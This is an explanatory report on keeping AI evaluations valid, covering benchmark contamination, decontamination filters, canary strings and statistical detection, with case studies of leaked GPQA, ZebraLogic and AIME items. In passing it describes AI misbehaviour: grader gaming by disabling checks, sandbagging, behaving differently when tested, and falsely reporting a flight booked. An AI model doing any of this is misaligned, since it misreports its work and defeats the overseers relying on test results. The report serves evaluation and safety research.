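# Keeping AI Evaluations Valid: Protecting Test Materials and Checking That Results Hold in Deployment

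## What must be true for a test result to tell us about a deployed AI system?

An AI evaluation runs an AI model on set tasks and scores what the model does. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and code. Companies release them as chatbots, as coding assistants, and as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers consult the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Government bodies use them to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and customers use them to choose between products.

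All of these people want to know about the released system in the hands of its users, but the evaluation observed one version of the model working on chosen tasks, usually before release. It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about the released system from those observations. Language models learn from text gathered in bulk, so a model may have trained on the test questions. It may also behave differently in use from how it behaved under test.

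### The parts of an evaluation

An item is a single question or problem with a criterion for success. A benchmark is a fixed, named set of items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one example, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each item is a reported problem from a popular Python project, which the model must fix by changing the project's code. The answer key is the material evaluators score a response against, such as reference answers, secret strings or, in this benchmark, software tests. The grader turns the response into a score. For SWE-bench Verified, it is a program that runs the tests and accepts a solution only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass.

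Grading with code is quick, cheap and repeatable, but it will fail a correct answer in an unexpected format. For open-ended responses, evaluators often use a second language model instead, with a rubric (written criteria for each scoring level). This model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and evaluators need to check them against human judgement, which is slow and expensive. The result also depends on what the grader examines. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" without having booked anything, so Anthropic separates the transcript (the full record of the attempt) from the outcome, which here is whether a reservation exists in the database.

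A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators usually run several trials per item and must decide how to combine the results. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding in all three of three independent trials, and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding in at least one. Requiring success in every trial suits a customer-service agent, which has to work every time, while requiring only one success suits a coding agent whose user can discard two bad drafts and keep the good one.

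The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, and the same model can score differently in a different scaffold. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) treat a reported score as the joint product of at least five things: the system, the software that runs the test, how hard evaluators work to draw out good performance, the population of tasks that the test items sample, and how far the test had leaked into training. They complain that leaderboards publish only the model and the score.

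Evaluators also need to specify which version of a model they tested. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, notes that one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning (further training for a purpose), tools or safeguards. The company that hosts a model can also change it, for instance by storing its parameters at lower numerical precision to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, therefore tells evaluators to record the model version and the provider alongside the results (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

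### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, such as fixing a bug in SWE-bench Verified. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". "Tried" is an awkward word for software, but the condition matters because a failed attempt is evidence of inability only if nothing else interfered, such as a confusing prompt, a missing tool or a refusal. Evaluators therefore adjust prompts, tools and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure, a process called elicitation.

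A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a sample item for risk aversion: would you prefer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500? On average, the three options pay $10, $15 and $5. A model that picks the certain $10 may be able to calculate these averages, but its choice is still evidence of a tendency. Scoring also differs from that of a capability evaluation, where more ability does not lower the chance of success. In the approach that *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on, each item has a lower and an upper bound for the tendency, so a model can fail by being either too cautious or too bold.

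A model can be capable of causing harm without tending to do so. The European Commission lists the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as one source of risk, and the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive, as a separate one. A model that could write an excellent fraudulent email may almost never write one. Anyone deciding whether to release it needs one test of whether it can write such an email and another of how often it does.

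### From a score to a release decision

Suppose a developer has a score and wants to act on it. The argument from the score to the decision has three steps:

1. The score reflects the model's ability or disposition, and not prior exposure to the test.
2. The grader scored the run as the designers intended.
3. What the model did under test carries over to real use.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes its account of validity from the theory of educational and psychological testing, in which validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the benchmark itself. A high score on Python bug fixes may support the claim that a model can fix similar bugs in similar projects, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a company can leave the model in charge of its software. On this account, evaluators should write down the inference they intend to draw, state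 the conditions under which it would hold, and limit the claim to what their evidence for those conditions supports.

**Prior exposure.** The first step fails when there is training contamination, meaning that the training data contains test items, answers or close paraphrases of them. Angulo and colleagues compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. An examiner cannot tell them apart from the mark. With a language model, outsiders generally cannot inspect the training data either. Angulo and colleagues add that prior access counts as contamination only relative to a claim. A model can know the capital of Mongolia because it read the answer somewhere, but a memorised proof is no evidence that it can prove new theorems.

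**Scoring.** The second step can fail because of what the model does during the test. It may obtain the answer, for example by finding it online, which cleaning the training data cannot prevent. It may also satisfy the grader without doing the task, for instance by commenting out a check that a faulty program would fail. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call this grader gaming. Calling such behavior "cheating" describes its effect on the measurement without implying a motive.

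Scoring errors can also lower a result. If a task's instructions don't say where to save a file, but the tests look for it in a particular folder, a capable agent that saves it elsewhere will fail. A grader may count a refusal to do a task as an inability to do it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designers had thought of.

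The third step, **carry-over**, can fail even when the score is a good measurement. Users bring longer and messier tasks than the test did, or the developer releases the model with different tools and safeguards. Code that passes every test may be unreadable to the people who maintain it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. And a pass/fail score can leave out what matters most for a release. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that fails because of a small syntax error and an agent that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project's code both score zero.

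### Internal and external validity

Researchers call these conditions internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if it is right about the test situation, meaning that nothing in the materials, the run or the scoring distorted it. This covers the first two steps, and the European Commission lists keeping test data out of training as one way to demonstrate it. External validity, the third step, means that the result holds outside the test situation. To show this, the Commission suggests, among other things, documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

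Both depend on the test measuring what it is named for, a property called construct validity. A multiple-choice chemistry quiz could measure laboratory skill poorly even if none of its questions had leaked and its scoring had no errors.

Whether a problem is internal or external can depend on what the evaluators claim to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity test that cuts the agent off after a fixed amount of computation. If the evaluators claim to measure the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, the cut-off distorts the measurement, which is an internal problem. If they claim only to measure this model in this scaffold with this computation limit, the measurement is sound, but real attackers may not stop at the same limit, which is an external problem. This is one more reason for evaluators to state their claims before testing.

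### A worked example

The effect of a leak is easy to calculate, but only with facts that evaluators usually lack. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a model can solve 50% of items of this kind when it hasn't seen them before. Suppose also that 30% of the items leaked into its training data and it gets 95% of those right.

| | Items | Share correct | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 60 | 95% | 57 |
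| Not leaked | 140 | 50% | 70 |
| Whole benchmark | 200 | 63.5% | 127 |

The developer reports a success rate of 63.5% for a model whose true rate is 50%. In general, if *p* is the true success rate, *f* the share of test items that leaked, and *q* the success rate on leaked items, the reported score is (1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*, and the error is *f*(*q* − *p*). Here the error is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.50), or 13.5 percentage points.

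An ordinary margin of error does not account for leaked test items. For 127 correct answers out of 200, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 70%, and the true value lies well outside it, because the interval reflects only chance in which items were sampled. With 2,000 items and the same leaked share, the interval would be narrower but still centered on the wrong value.

The score alone also isn't enough to work out how many items a model can truly solve. A model would get the same 63.5% if it truly solved 63.5% of the items and none had leaked, or if it truly solved only 32% but half of the benchmark had leaked and it again got 95% of the leaked half right.

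The leak also distorts comparisons between models, because it inflates the scores of weak models most: they would otherwise have missed more of the leaked items. A second model with a true rate of 90% and the same leak would score only 91.5%, so the real gap of 40 points between the two models would shrink to 28. A third model that solves 60% and never trained on any of the items would rank below the model that solves 50%.

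If the evaluators knew which 60 items had leaked, they could drop them and score the other 140, which gives 70 out of 140 and the right answer. (This assumes that the leaked items were no easier or harder than the rest.)

### Which way the error runs

Whether a leak makes a model look more or less dangerous depends on the kind of test. If the 200 items measure a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60%, the leak raises the model's score above that threshold and causes a false alarm. The developer delays the release or restricts access because of an ability the model does not have. If the items instead measure a useful capability, such as reading medical records, the same 13.5-point increase leads a hospital to buy a system that will perform worse than advertised.

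A dangerous-capability test can understate what a model can do even when contamination has raised its score. Missing tools, refusals, a small computing budget and deliberate underperformance by the model (sandbagging) all lower the score, and an evaluator who sees only the total cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. If people get used to blaming leaks for high scores, a developer could also use contamination as an excuse to ignore a high score that reflects a real capability.

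Training on test items is more directly dangerous when a safety test measures propensity, because the resulting error hides the risk the test was meant to find. Suppose the 200 items are prompts that tempt a model to flatter the user with false praise, and the model does so on 20% of unfamiliar prompts. The developer has trained it, perhaps without knowing, on 30% of the test prompts together with well-behaved replies, and it flatters on only 2% of those. By the same formula, the measured flattery rate would be 14.6%. If all 200 prompts had been in the training data, the measured rate would be 2%, while users writing their own prompts would still get flattery 20% of the time.

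Training on such prompts can be legitimate. Developers do train models to behave well, and the improvement is real if it carries over to prompts that weren't used in training. But a low rate of flattery on the training prompts could mean either that the model's disposition has changed or that it has memorised 200 replies. Telling these apart requires testing the model on prompts that were absent from training.

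## How do test items get into training data, and how do developers keep them out?

Developers train a language model in stages, and test items can get in at any of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. Next, a shorter stage called midtraining or annealing uses a smaller, higher-quality selection of text with more mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. Post-training then uses example conversations and practice tasks to turn the model into an assistant. Nobody can read all the pretraining text. Developers pick the sources for the later stages one by one, but some of the best-documented leaks still happened there.

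### Routes into the training data

Test items most simply get into training data when a web crawler collects a benchmark file from a public website. Developers can easily remove that file, but it is rarely the only copy. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A paper may print sample items in an appendix, and forum users may work through a single hard question. People who run a benchmark also publish their models' answers to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company found rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by language models for AIME, an American mathematics competition, in its training data.

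Other test items arrive inside collections assembled for training. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) gives figures for OLMo-2, an open model whose training data anyone can search. The researchers searched the data for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each problem in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. They found matches for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough (52.9%). With 25 words, which almost never match by chance, they found matches for 77 of 219 (35.2%). In the general web text in the data, the same searches found matches for only 8.1% and 6.8%, so most of the copies were in the mathematics collections.

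Test and training tasks can also come from the same source. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test of 450 items, of which 175 (38.9%) shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The test and the training data both drew on one pool of logic problems. The researchers had checked their other sources for overlap but skipped this one because they assumed the pool was used only for evaluation. Removing the leaked items changed the scores of the model versions they were comparing by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, so the leak had distorted the comparison as well as the scores.

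Training data can also contain the answers to tests that nobody has leaked. Suppose researchers write private questions about clinical genetics from published case reports that are on the web. A model can recall the link between a gene and a disease from those reports without having been trained on the question. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary leak by asking whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. It would not have done so for the genetics questions, or for a forecasting question about an event that took place before the model's training data ends.

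Test items can also enter training data through synthetic data. To get more use out of good web pages, developers have a language model rewrite them, translate them or turn them into questions and answers, then train on the results, sometimes several times. If a page quoted a test item, the rewritten page may contain a paraphrase of it. Some developers also have models paraphrase benchmark material on purpose, and one such project went wrong in 2026.

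### How rephrased GPQA questions got into Soofi S

Soofi S is an open model for German and English from a German research consortium, which documented and published the model's training data in unusual detail. In July 2026, shortly after the release, outsiders reading that data found rephrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Some were from GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report.

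Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trace the accidental use of GPQA test items in their training data to a label. Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of practice items separate from the test. The team followed the common and fairly harmless practice of paraphrasing these splits, using 25 benchmarks in English and German, and called the result QA-base. GPQA has no training split, but its whole test set is a single split with the default label "train" on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. The team's software chose splits by name, so it selected the test set.

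QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the annealing stage, and the GPQA questions were only a part of that. During this stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Its scores also rose by 18.3 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The 11.1-point rise on GPQA Diamond therefore gave the team no reason to investigate. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of that rise came from the leaked questions.

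Before anyone noticed that the GPQA Diamond score was inflated, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had already reported that the German-heavy training data improved it by 9.6 points over an Nvidia model with the same architecture.

An audit then found the same labelling error for three more benchmarks, but the team does not report results on any of them. The team removed GPQA from its results, recomputed the averages for every model in the comparison and published a corrected QA-base. It does not list retraining the model among its corrections. For future models, it will check each dataset against a list of approved splits, which addresses the cause of the leak. It will also screen training data for word sequences that appear in its tests. This screening might well have missed this leak, because the questions were paraphrased and half of them were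 translated into German.

Consortium members cite the episode as an argument for openness, and they have a point, because the leak would have looked like ordinary progress if the training set had been closed. They also cite a test on withheld data that confirmed the model's results. That test was not independent, because Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium and helped build the model.

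### How the filters work

Decontamination usually begins with an exact search, in which a program deletes any training document that contains a test item word for word. For multiple-choice tests, Anthropic deletes a document if it contains five or more exact question-and-answer pairs. This rule removes copies of the benchmark file, but not a forum post that quotes only one question and its answer.

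The next method looks for shared sequences of words. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and a typical filter removes a document that shares a 13-gram with a test item. Take this invented item:

> A baker sells 48 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. Each roll costs 2 euros. How much money does the baker take in over the whole day?

The item has 32 words, so it contains 20 different 13-grams, and a verbatim copy matches all of them. Changing the thirteenth word from "in" to "during" and the twenty-sixth from "baker" to "shop" leaves no unchanged run longer than 12 words, so the copy passes the filter with 30 of its 32 words intact.

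A shorter sequence length would catch that copy, but not this one:

> A bakery sold buns for 2 euros each. It sold 48 before noon and half as many after noon. How much money did it take in that day?

The longest sequence of words the two versions of the problem share is "2 euros". Anyone who can solve one version can solve the other, and the answer to both is 144 euros. A filter strict enough to catch a match that short would also remove a large amount of unrelated text from the training data.

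Even moderately short sequences produce false matches. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small model that screens prompts for attacks and harmful requests, reports a check that included items as short as five words. The check flagged eleven more items in one of the paper's tests, all stock greetings or filler text.

Fuzzy matching can catch copies with small edits because it measures how much of the text overlaps. Anthropic compares all the 20-token sequences in its longer evaluations with those in its training documents, and drops a document if the overlap exceeds 40%. A 1,000-token copy contains 981 such sequences. Changing one token changes at most 20 of them, so ten scattered edits would still leave about 80% intact, and the filter would catch the copy. But a thorough paraphrase shares hardly any 20-token sequences with the original, so fuzzy matching misses it.

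To find paraphrases, researchers turn to embeddings. An embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Researchers compute it between each test item and each training passage and look at the closest matches. The two bakery problems should be close together, but so might a third problem about rolls that requires different arithmetic. A person or another language model therefore has to read the candidates and decide which ones are the same problem. Doing this for trillions of tokens is expensive.

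### Paraphrased test items in the Olmo 3 data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the largest search of this kind so far, which covers the training data of Olmo 3, another open model. According to *How Much Is Left Matters*, Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark matches from the midtraining and post-training data but left the pretraining data unfiltered. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for "semantic duplicates", training passages with the same content as a test item in different words. They embedded 1% of the data for the base model and all the data used to turn it into an assistant. For two coding benchmarks, they then took the 100 passages closest to each test item and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates.

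All 257 tasks in MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 77.5% of the 468 competition problems in CodeForces. When the researchers checked only the closest passage, the CodeForces figure dropped to 28.4%, which suggests that a deeper search would find more.

These figures also include passages that contained only part of a problem, or more than the problem. And 100% does not mean that MBPP leaked 257 times, because people who never saw MBPP have probably written the same beginner's exercise many times. The researchers say that such duplicates may have arisen independently. The duplicates hardly matter for a claim that a model can do beginners' exercises, but they matter a good deal for a claim that it can solve problems unlike any in its training data.

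The search also found test items copied in their original wording. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that the Olmo 3 developers use as a test. At least 49.5% of the puzzles were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last part of post-training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. This dataset was public and had supposedly been filtered. The developers' model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first step of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the data for the second step and attributed that step's gain to better reasoning. They think the final 4.5 points probably came from training on the puzzles themselves.

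To find out whether training on duplicates raises scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark, together with worked solutions by a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or the range of percentages where they tried several kinds of rewording.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Rewordings: trained half | Rewordings: other half |
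|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The clearest result came from the murder mysteries, where training on reworded versions helped as much as training on exact copies. The model improved just as much on mysteries it had not trained on. It can't have memorised those, so it must have learned how this kind of mystery works. Yet its score on a different benchmark of detective stories stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's type of question and at little else.

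The other two benchmarks fit this account less well. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help much, and one kind of rewording made the model worse. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles, though, which makes the comparison less clear. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in coding.

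In a last experiment, the researchers trained one copy of Olmo 3 on 10,000 clean examples and another on the same set with 500 examples swapped for reworded murder mysteries, a proportion of duplicates they considered realistic. The clean copy scored 50.0%. The contaminated copy scored 66.4% on the mysteries whose rewordings it had trained on and 54.4% on the rest. When they repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3, the gap between the two halves was similar but the results were otherwise noisy. They based the proportion on MBPP, whose duplicates are extremely common, but had found no duplicates of the murder mysteries. The proportion is plausible for simple coding tasks but probably much too high for long invented stories.

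Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is worse than other models. They could search its data only because its developers had published it. They expect more paraphrases in closed training sets, because those sets are larger and many developers now rewrite text on purpose.

### Canary strings

All of these filters compare training text with test items, so they fail when the two look different enough. Developers can avoid the comparison by filtering out documents that contain a canary string, a long random sequence of characters. The string would practically never occur by chance, so any document that contains it almost certainly has something to do with a benchmark. The practice goes back to BIG-bench ("Beyond the Imitation Game"), a large benchmark from 2022. Later benchmarks introduced their own strings, and many also included the BIG-bench string so that developers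 who had never heard of the new test would still filter it out.

A canary string works only if the benchmark's creators put it in every file and everyone who copies or discusses the items includes it too. The developer must then search the training data for the string and drop the documents that contain it. Anthropic reports doing this for the BIG-bench string and for another from the Alignment Research Center, sometimes dropping whole collections of associated documents.

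Each of these steps can fail. Someone who pastes a question into a forum is unlikely to include the string. A dataset maintainer may keep the questions and answers but discard the header containing the string. Paraphrasing and translation tend to remove it too, because its random characters add nothing to the meaning of the question.

Developers may also choose not to filter on the marker string. Google does not, according to an employee with direct knowledge of its Gemini models, and instead filters out text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the marker is present. This also catches the many copies that have lost their marker. Critics point out that a marked document can reveal a test without quoting any of its questions, for instance by describing how the test works or recording a model's reasoning during it. A developer could use both methods to catch both kinds of text.

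Some models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can recite the BIG-bench canary string. This shows that they trained on text containing the string, which could have been a test file or just a blog post about canary strings. Anthropic says it filters out text containing the string, and it is not publicly known how the string still got into Claude Opus 4.5's training data.

### Publishing a test in a form that resists training

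Benchmark authors can also make the files harder to train on by encrypting them and publishing the password alongside. A crawler then collects an unreadable file, but a researcher can still open it in a minute. This prevents accidental training only until somebody posts the decrypted questions. Authors can instead require users to accept a licence or request access. Even then, Al-Lawati and colleagues warn, the items may get into training data indirectly, through merged datasets or through distillation, in which one model trains on the output of another. Authors can also keep the questions private altogether, and a later section discusses who gets to see them in that case.

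Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a dataset that models can answer but cannot learn from. It relies on a difference between training and using a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. As a transformer processes a prompt, it computes two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. It can then generate its answer from the cache and one further vector, without the text of the prompt, whereas the researchers argue that training requires the text. Benchmark developers would therefore publish the cache, the further vector and the correct answer, but keep the question's text private.

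They set three requirements:

- Recovering the question from the published numbers must be impractical.
- A model must give roughly the same answer from the numbers as from the text.
- Users must be able to convert the numbers for other models.

The third is necessary because one model can't directly use a cache made by another. Benchmark authors would produce the cache with a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would compute a translation from that model to theirs.

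The first requirement looks hard to meet. In a standard transformer, a token's value vector at the first layer depends only on the token itself and, in some designs, its position. Anyone who has the anchor model can compute this vector for every token in its vocabulary, then recover the question by finding the match at each position. To prevent this, authors would have to hide or disguise the first layer, but a model needs that layer to write any answer longer than one token. Until someone solves this problem, the proposal encodes the question but doesn't stop anyone with the anchor model from decoding it.

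### Safety tests leak too

Safety tests get into training data by the same routes. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports an audit of its test sets, which found that 21.3% of the test prompts in one of them, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the training data. Of the 1,964 prompts in Aegis-2.0, 176 were word-for-word matches with real content. A screening model should recognise a harmful prompt it was trained on, but users need protection against prompts that were not in its training data.

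The same audit shows how translated test items get past a filter. Two of the tests, one in Russian and one in English, are derived from the same original items. Both concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The scan found an overlap of only 0.07% for the English test, but the developers caution that this does not show that the test is independent of the training data, because the scan compared texts only within a single language.

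Published transcripts of safety tests can also end up in training data. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, often release full records of a model lying to its overseers or undermining a task in a staged scenario. A later model that trains on those records could learn to recognise the scenario. It could also pick up the bad behaviour, since language models learn to continue text like the text they have seen. A filter for test questions may miss such a transcript, which might contain pages of model output and only a line or two of the original prompt. This makes Anthropic's advice in the Claude Opus 4.5 card especially important for safety research. Anthropic recommends that people who use public evaluations attach canary strings to the models' responses, in addition to the strings that authors put in the tests.

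### What developers disclose

Anthropic describes how it tried to keep test items out of Claude Opus 4.5's training data in enough detail for others to criticise. It gives three filters and their thresholds, describes a manual search of the data for fragments of the tests, and reports a failure. One AIME question asks for a probability as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and then for *m* + *n*. The model made a mistake and arrived at 27,903/32,768, then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the question. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation and went on to find AIME material still in the training data.

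The company also had to correct the card, where it had first stated that it trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It had also trained on the public test set. The card's chart for this benchmark showed scores on that test set, which mean very little for a model trained on it. Anthropic replaced them with scores on a third, semi-private set that it had not trained on.

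Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows what a developer can do when filtering fails. According to Hugo Bowne's online summary of the card, the company had filtered both text and images but still found test items in its training data. These included most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, and a large share of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test that combines pictures and text. For CharXiv, the company wrote 100 altered questions of similar difficulty. The model did slightly better on these than on the originals, and Anthropic reported the score. It saw no way to write equivalent questions for MMMU-Pro, so it left that benchmark out.

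OpenAI and Anthropic made different decisions about SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cited training leakage and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Two months later, Anthropic found some signs of memorisation in Mythos Preview's solutions on SWE-bench but still reported the results, because the model kept its lead however strictly the company excluded suspicious solutions. This is reasonable support for the claim that the model is ahead of others. It is weaker evidence of how many bugs the model would fix in an unfamiliar project, and it doesn't address the faulty tests.

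Even disclosures this detailed cover only some of the routes. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 41 documents, about half of them releases from seven organisations and the rest evaluation papers. The coders checked whether each document addressed five kinds of exposure: leaked items, source documents, events that had already happened, familiar question patterns, and answers a model obtains during the test. No document addressed all five. The coders often disagreed about which kinds applied to a document, so the audit's more detailed results are not very reliable.

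## How can contamination be detected, and how much does it change a score?

People who could search the models' training data found GPQA questions in Soofi S's and ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's. Nobody outside the company can search the training data of most commercial models, so outsiders have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. They can examine the probabilities the model assigns to the text of a test, compare its scores on old and new items, or prompt it to reproduce the items. Evidence of a leak doesn't show how many points it added, so some researchers have contaminated models on purpose to measure the effect.

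### Likelihood tests

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator can run the model on an existing text and record the probability it assigns to each token in that text. Training raises these probabilities for the training text, so unusually high values suggest that the model was trained on the text being tested. Using these probabilities to infer whether a text was in the training data is called membership inference. Anyone who runs an open model can compute the probabilities, but many commercial services do not provide them.

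The simplest method averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the whole text. Its weakness is that clichés and boilerplate get high probabilities whether or not the model has seen them before. A popular alternative, Min-K% Prob, ignores the easy tokens and averages only over *E*, the K% of tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*), summed over the tokens *xᵢ* in *E*

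With K = 10, the score of a 20-token text depends only on its two least likely tokens. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the score is about −5.8. If it gave them 0.1 and 0.2, the score is about −2.0. A new text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, but such words become predictable when the model has trained on the text many times. The evaluator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

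How well this works depends mostly on how many copies of a test item are in the training data. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, except that one also received benchmark items in varying numbers of copies. The table shows how well Min-K% Prob distinguished the inserted items from unseen ones, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

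| Copies in training data | WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | MMLU (broad knowledge) | PopQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.549 | 0.555 |
| 16 | 0.661 | 0.769 | 0.724 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

This method can barely detect a single copy in 500 billion tokens, but it should easily find benchmark items that people have pasted all over the web.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compared 18 detection methods on OLMo 2, whose public training data let them check which texts the model had seen. They matched the seen and unseen texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of only 0.68. One of these, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's probabilities for a text with how far a file-compression program can shrink it. The average slightly understates how useful the methods are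 to evaluators, because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. On midtraining data, which included problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the compression method averaged 0.78.

### Testing the order of the items

An evaluator can combine weak signals from the individual items in a benchmark into strong evidence of contamination. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this that needs the model's probabilities but not its training data or parameters.

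A benchmark file lists its items in some order, and in many benchmarks this order is arbitrary. A model that has never trained on the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other. A model that has trained on it may have learned which item follows which. The evaluator therefore computes the probability of the whole file in the published order and in *m* random shuffles, and counts the number *k* of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order. The p-value is

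*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*m* + 1)

The 99 shuffles and the published order make 100 orders, and without contamination each is equally likely to score highest. If no shuffle scores as high as the published order, *k* = 0 and *p* = 1/100 = 0.01. An uncontaminated model would give a result this extreme in only 1% of tests.

The number of shuffles limits how small this p-value can get. With 99 shuffles, it cannot go below 0.01, however badly the test has leaked. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into 50 pieces, shuffle the items within each piece, and check whether the published order scores above the average shuffle across the pieces. For one test set with ten copies in the training data, this method gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion, while the simple version gave its smallest possible value.

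They checked both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with ten test sets hidden in its training data. Both versions detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They also tested four public models of the time on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions, is borderline given how many tests they ran.

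The method detects contamination only if the model trained on the items in their published order. It misses reworded items and items that the model saw one at a time in forum posts. The published order must also be arbitrary. If the items are numbered, or near-duplicates sit next to each other, a model that never trained on the benchmark may also assign a higher probability to the published order. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark creators to shuffle their items before publishing and to say that they did, which is easy and makes the p-value trustworthy.

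### Fresh items of equal difficulty

An evaluator who can only ask the model questions can write new ones and compare scores. Suppose a model gets 70% of 500 published items right and 62% of 500 new items of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.62 × 0.38/500) ≈ 0.030

so the gap of 8 points is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 2 to 14 points. With only 100 items in each set, the same 8 points would be 1.2 standard errors and prove nothing. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's check of CharXiv, where a comparison with 100 altered questions could easily have missed an inflation of a few points.

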